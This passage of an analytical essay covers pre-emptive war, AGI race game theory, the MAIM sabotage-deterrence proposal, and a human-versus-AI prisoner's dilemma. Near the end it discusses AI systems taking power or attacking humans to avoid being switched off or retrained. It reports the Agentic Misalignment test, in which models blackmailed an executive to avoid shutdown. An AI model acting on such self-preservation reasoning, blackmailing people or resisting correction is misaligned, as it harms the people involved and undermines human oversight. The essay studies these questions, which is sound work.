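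Most international lawyers think the 2026 attack does not qualify under either meaning. Just Security describes a broad consensus that neither Israel nor the United States faced an actual or imminent armed attack. Even Michael Schmitt, who had been open to regarding Israel's June 2025 operation as lawful, did not take that view of the new one. Another Just Security article applies Webster's phrase "no choice of means" to the American letter to the UN of 10 March. Force wasn't necessary if talks could still have dealt with the threat, and the two sides had been talking that same week.

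American officials also changed their account of the threat. According to Fair Observer's *International Law Won't Save Us in the Iran War* (2026), they first cited an imminent Iranian threat, then an Israeli decision to attack, which Washington chose not to prevent. On the later account, the United States was pre-empting Iranian retaliation for an attack by Israel, an American ally. This is pre-emption in a narrow military sense, but Israel and the United States could have removed the danger by not attacking.

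Calling preventive attacks pre-emptive is an older habit. The US Department of Defense's dictionary, which Lindley quotes, required "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent" for pre-emption and had a separate entry for prevention. Yet President Bush's National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for attacks on threats that might be years away. *Hitting First*, a collection of essays on the policy, records that critics saw a reckless break with doctrine while defenders saw a timely adaptation of an accepted right. The invasion of Iraq, which RAND classes as preventive, followed in 2003. The label matters because people accept pre-emption on the basis of cases like a raised gun, where the evidence is plain to see. As the Carnegie Council article argues, pre-emption is more legitimate than prevention because of this stronger evidence, not because of any deeper moral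 difference.

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Michael Walzer set a slightly different standard for striking first. He argued that a state may attack if an enemy plainly means it harm, is actively preparing, and would become much more dangerous if left alone, even if the enemy isn't hours from striking. The attack must respond to something the enemy has deliberately done, and boasts and ordinary military preparations aren't enough. He thought Israel met this standard in 1967, even though he doubted that Egypt meant to start the war.

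The law also differs from Schelling's arithmetic, in which the greater the harm from a surprise attack, the smaller the chance of one that justifies striking first, even down to half a per cent. RAND reports that most legal scholars reject this sliding scale and hold that the size of the possible harm doesn't change how certain a government must be of an attack before striking first. A frightened government may find the legal rule perverse, because it might have to accept a small risk of annihilation. But letting every government strike on a half-per-cent suspicion would give all its rivals a much better reason to expect an attack, and so to strike first themselves.

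## Advanced AI as the feared option

Writers on AI use the pre-emption argument in two ways. Some worry that a state will attack a rival because the rival is about to gain decisive power from AI. Others worry that humans and AI systems will attack each other, since each may be able to disable the other. Both arguments concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which could do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and *superintelligence*, which would far surpass people at nearly all of it.

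### A race that disaster doesn't deter

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) asked why two states would hurry to deploy AGI if both thought it might cause a catastrophe. He compared the decision with a nuclear first strike.

Let V be the value of winning, I the cost of acting and p the chance of success. In the nuclear case, success means disarming the enemy, and failure brings retaliation that costs D. A state that waits gets 0, so striking pays only if

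V > (I + (1 − p)D) / p.

The more destructive the retaliation, the larger the prize has to be.

In the AI race, p is the chance that the AGI behaves as its makers intend. If it doesn't, the catastrophe costs both states D, whichever of them deployed it. The state that deploys first can expect pV − (1 − p)D − I. If it waits and its rival deploys, it wins nothing and can still expect to lose (1 − p)D. That loss is the same either way, so it drops out, and deploying first is better if

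V > I / p.

In the next table, I is 10 and p is 80 per cent.

| Loss in a catastrophe (D) | Prize that justifies a nuclear strike | Prize that makes a state deploy AGI before its rival | Prize that makes deploying AGI worthwhile in itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 262.5 | 12.5 | 262.5 |

Tan calls the gap between the last two columns the "suicide region". If D is 100 and the prize is worth 25, a state that deploys expects to lose 10, while a state that lets its rival deploy expects to lose 20. Both states therefore race, and a worse catastrophe widens the gap.

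A greater danger can even speed up the race if each state thinks its own AGI would be safer. Suppose a state puts its own chance of success at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70. If D is 100, deploying first reduces its expected loss from a catastrophe by 10. That fully offsets what the state loses by acting, so any prize, however small, is enough to justify deploying first.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is less clear-cut than it looks, because Tan's two cases differ mainly in what each side expects the other to do. His nuclear example assumes that a state is safe if it waits, while his AI race assumes that the rival is certain to deploy if the state waits. The nuclear example therefore leaves out the fear of being struck first, though in Schelling's game a more damaging surprise attack can make striking first more attractive.

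Suppose the model also includes a 10 per cent chance that the rival will hold back too. The prize needed to make a state deploy first is then 15 when D is 100, 37.5 when D is 1,000 and 262.5 when D is 10,000. The size of the disaster matters again, because waiting now has some chance of preventing it.

Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful result in a 2025 model for RAND. In their game, both states can safely hold back if the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because states in the RAND model choose before the race begins, while those in his model are already racing. But states can change course during a race, so Tan's result depends on each state having given up hope that the other will do so.

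### Whether the winner takes everything

Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. If the loser kept a share S of the prize, the prize value at which a state deploys first would rise to I / ((1 − 2S)p). In the example with D at 100, a 40 per cent share would raise it from 12.5 to 62.5, which is also the level at which deployment benefits the two states jointly. With equal shares, no prize would be large enough to start a race. Tan therefore suggests a treaty to share the gains. He also suggests a deposit that developers would lose if they deployed AGI without a safety certificate. The ideal deposit would be twice the loss from a global catastrophe, which he admits nobody could afford.

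In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that a state that lost the AGI race might keep a share without any treaty if it could still retaliate. To conquer a nuclear power, a state with AGI would have to destroy nearly all of that power's weapons or stop nearly all of its warheads. Fearon doubts that AGI could do either reliably, because nobody could rehearse the operation.

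The defender would have many ways to respond, even without AGI of its own. It could cut its command systems off from outside networks, build decoys, or choose between plans by tossing coins, so that no intelligence could predict its choice. If the oceans became transparent, it could move missile submarines into a large lake such as Superior or Baikal. It could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the enemy's cities if the enemy had a near-perfect missile shield.

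Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy but is very hard to invade because it has nuclear weapons. Even an enemy made much richer by AGI would find a nuclear-armed country very hard to invade. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A country defending its survival will usually accept more risk than one trying to dominate it.

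This is a strong reply to Tan's claim that the winner would end the loser's sovereignty, at least if the loser is China, Russia or the United States. It is weaker for countries without nuclear weapons, and for nuclear powers facing losses too small to be worth a nuclear war, such as a disputed island or a large share of world trade.

However, Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI. A government that thinks its rival is close to what Bostrom called a "safe first strike" may attack, even if no such strike is possible. Fearon thinks a planned nuclear attack of this kind is unlikely. He worries more about mutual fear in a severe crisis, and better first-strike weapons would increase that fear.

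### When an agreement would hold

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on AI chips that could prove what they have computed, worked out when two powers would keep an agreement to limit AI. They set the value of cooperation at 1, and the value of both losing the race and suffering a catastrophe at 0. Neither side gains by secretly breaking the agreement if

value of winning × chance of no catastrophe × chance that the defector wins < 1.

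Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and an unrestricted race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The agreement holds if a side that cheats first has less than about a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning were worth 2, the limit would be about 56 per cent.

If the race is dangerous enough, cheating is never worthwhile, however large the cheat's lead. Aarne and Petrie put the threshold at 1 divided by the value of winning, which is 67 per cent here. But their own condition gives 1 minus that figure, or 33 per cent, so their agreement holds, whatever the lead, at a lower level of danger than they thought.

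In another respect it is more fragile, because the condition covers only the case where the partner is keeping the agreement. A side that suspects its partner of cheating must also consider the risk of being left behind. The table below applies Schelling's rule to the same example. If both sides cheat at the same time, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.675.

| Chance that the first to cheat wins | Value of cheating first | Value of being cheated | Highest chance of cheating at which keeping the agreement is still better |
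|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.81 | 0.54 | 58% |
| 70% | 0.95 | 0.41 | 17% |
| 80% | 1.08 | 0.27 | None |

In the middle row, the agreement passes Aarne and Petrie's test, but a side that thinks its partner is more than 17 per cent likely to cheat should abandon it. Fast detection helps with both problems, because a side that cheats and is caught early has only a slightly better than even chance of winning.

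Aarne and Petrie considered chips that would report violations and chips that would block forbidden work. With blocking chips, a state that found a way around the restriction would gain a larger lead, because its rivals' chips would still be restricted. Chips that only report violations avoid this problem, but they let every side quickly turn its computers to forbidden work once the agreement breaks down.

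### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build a superintelligence before it succeeded. It would fear that the rival would dominate it, or would lose control of the system and endanger everyone. They wanted to turn this danger into a form of deterrence called *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, and expected states to enforce limits on AI by threatening sabotage.

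Under MAIM, each side would threaten to disrupt any project that seemed to be heading for sole control of superintelligence. It might start by secretly corrupting the training of an AI model, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally fire missiles at data centres. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop better AI without human help. To make this safer, states would discuss in advance what each would do at every stage of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let each other inspect them.

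MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but it relies on the threat to strike first, not on retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison doesn't help their case much, because the strikes on Iran led to the loss of inspections, and MAIM would need inspections to become stable.

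#### Seeing what the rival is doing

Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that neither side could judge the other's progress well enough. Spies can count chips and data centres, but they can't photograph a better algorithm, which may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model built with far fewer resources than its American rivals had used.

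The United States might mistakenly sabotage chips that China was stockpiling for an ordinary cloud computing service, or it might miss a real breakthrough. Either mistake could be dangerous. Arnold also feared a spiral of pre-emptive strikes on AI projects. Spying could add to the tension, because an agent who can check a rival's progress can also steal its secrets.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that governments would have these fears anyway, but a government that announces it will attack if it sees certain signs also gives its rival a reason to hide those signs. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon, thinks a long period of uncertainty about who has what is so dangerous that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, disagrees because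 companies and governments in a hurry cut corners on safety.

#### Where to draw the line

Nuclear deterrence usually aims to prevent an unmistakable act, such as an invasion or a missile launch. AI research becomes automated gradually, so a state can keep advancing in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that as an AI system gets better at programming in general, it also gets better at AI research. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government knows less than they do.

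MIRI also found the proposal circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact line. The United States has never said how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to bring a severe response, but nobody has taken the grid down. They also think a recursion would need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for minor sabotage as a warning. The warnings could work if progress is that slow. But the start of a recursion could be less obvious than a power cut, and two governments could honestly disagree about whether it had happened.

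#### Whether sabotage would work

MIRI doubted that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers watch training closely and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI's author had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects but never stopped them.

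The threat of a delay may not deter a government that expects to rule the world or be ruled by a rival. A state might have to threaten things unrelated to AI instead, which could easily lead to a wider war. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place, because other states can see these activities. That would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

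Developers could also make their projects harder to attack by moving computers underground or spreading training across many sites. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missile strikes alone and become dangerously unstable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks the threat of attack already lacks credibility, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

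Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are hard to hide or bury, and that protecting them would slow a developer down. They add that if a state went ahead anyway and refused to negotiate, others would have good evidence that it wanted to dominate them. This inference is weak, because a state might protect its data centres for the same reason it protects its power stations. Treating such protection as proof of aggression is an example of the security dilemma that Herz and Jervis described.

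### The debate in 2026

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argued that AI lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective. Delaney later reviewed both sides in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thought China was 60 per cent likely to delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and the United States was 60 per cent likely to back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these estimates gives a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM slows AI development.

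These estimates are one analyst's guesses, but they separate the points on which people disagree. They imply about a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is a substantial risk of war. Delaney also notes that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because Russia has little hope of catching up.

Researchers at RAND have proposed something close to the opposite of MAIM. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make the projects harder to attack by hiding, spreading out and duplicating their parts. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would justify a desperate strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, along with ways to counter an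 enemy's new AI-enabled weapons.

Supporters of MAIM want AI projects to remain vulnerable, while the RAND researchers want to protect them. Both camps appeal to the Cold War, when protecting missiles from attack made nuclear rivals safer. But a protected submarine only preserves its owner's ability to retaliate, whereas a protected AI project might let its owner finish a weapon that makes retaliation impossible. If Fearon is right that no such weapon is likely, protection should reassure both rivals. If he is wrong, each rival has a reason to attack before the other's protection is complete, which is the kind of preventive motive Powell described.

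*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives some support to the pessimists. In its basic game, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does best to sabotage the other, so both do. Adding powerful new weapons or possible pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse. Root found conditions for cooperation only when he included shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control. This result agrees with the earlier RAND model and conflicts with Tan's claim that shared danger makes no difference.

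Nobody has tested any of these models against how governments behave, and their results depend heavily on what they assume happens to a state that waits. In Tan's game, a state that waits loses everything because its rival never waits. In Aarne and Petrie's model, states can detect cheating in time, and in Mazarr's, they can recover from falling behind.

### Humans and AI systems as each other's threat

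In the other use of the argument, the two sides are humanity and an AI system whose goals differ from people's. Humans can switch the system off or retrain it to change its goals, and a sufficiently capable system might be able to take power from humans. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued that the two sides would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma.

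The numbers below are invented to show the structure. The middle column is the situation without rights for AI systems.

| Outcome for one side | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both leave each other alone | 3 | 13 |
| It attacks a peaceful rival | 5 | 5 |
| Both attack | 1 | 1 |
| It is peaceful and the rival attacks | 0 | 0 |

Without trade, attacking a peaceful rival benefits the attacker, who gains the resources the rival would have used and no longer has to worry about it. Humans who do this to an AI might not think of it as an attack, because companies replace and retrain their models as ordinary business. An AI system could therefore expect to lose its goals even if no one is hostile to it.

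Salib and Goldstein thought that a right not to suffer needless harm would do little to change this, because humans would still gain by breaking such a promise and the AI system would know it. They proposed giving AI systems the basic economic rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. Humans and AI systems could then trade. An AI system might design medicines in exchange for computing power, keep what it earned and go to court if a customer didn't pay.

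The last column adds a trade worth 1 a year to each side, with a 90 per cent chance each year of continuing to the next, for a total expected value of 10. With this trade, attacking a peaceful partner means giving up 13 to get 5. Small, repeated deals also let either side test the other without risking much. The students in Abbink and colleagues' rocket experiment also struck much less often when they could trade.

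But trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which the fear of attack remains and can lead to a defensive pre-emptive attack. Peace is robust with these payoffs, because under Schelling's rule a side should wait unless its rival is more than 89 per cent likely to attack. If the victim of an attack loses 99 instead of ending up with 0, that threshold falls to about 7 per cent. Permanent loss of control over the future would be at least that bad for humanity, so peace would require either enormous gains from trade or a very low chance that an attack would succeed.

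#### Whether AI systems have such goals

The game applies only to an AI system whose goals last long enough for it to plan how to achieve them. The system doesn't need to be conscious or fear death, because a system that wants almost anything will usually get less of it if humans switch it off. A system with no lasting goals has no reason to attack and no use for property.

There is some evidence of self-protective behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic tested models in the role of an email assistant at an invented firm. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the assistant down and that he was having an affair. Models from several companies often threatened to expose him, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the results are weak evidence of how often such behaviour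 would occur in normal use. A single threat in a test also does not show that a model has goals that would last for years of trading.

It is also unclear who would hold the rights. A company can run thousands of copies of a model and replace that model a few months later. If one copy signs a contract, another may not honor it, and a court would have trouble punishing either.

If developers learn to build AI systems that accept being switched off, the conflict won't arise. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is therefore mainly a fallback in case they don't. But lawmakers would probably have to decide on AI rights before they knew whether developers had succeeded.

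#### Whether rights would make humans less safe

An AI system with money could buy computers, hire people and pay for lobbying. Trade would give it a reason to keep the peace but would also make it more dangerous, which might give humans a motive for preventive attack.

The off switch creates a further problem, because a right to own property means little to a system that its developer can delete at any time. To give the system a real stake in peace, the rights would have to limit deletion and retraining, which are among the main tools people have for dealing with an AI system that goes wrong. The rights also won't reassure the system if humans can easily revoke them, but making them irrevocable could be a disastrous mistake.

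The value of trade may also fall as AI improves. Under the economic principle of *comparative advantage*, even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade by concentrating on what they do best and buying the rest. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one. This principle shows that trading is better than leaving the other side alone, but a much stronger AI system would be choosing between trading and taking the other side's land and energy, and the principle doesn't show that trading is the better of those two.

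In another paper, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applied the bargaining theory of war to AI systems and humans. He concluded that the two sides would be especially likely to misjudge each other's strength, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, and that sudden jumps in those capabilities would shift power and create commitment problems. His remedies include better measurement and a cap on how fast AI systems improve. A cap would make a deal between humans and AI systems easier to keep, but states that feared falling behind each other would have a strong reason to exceed the cap.
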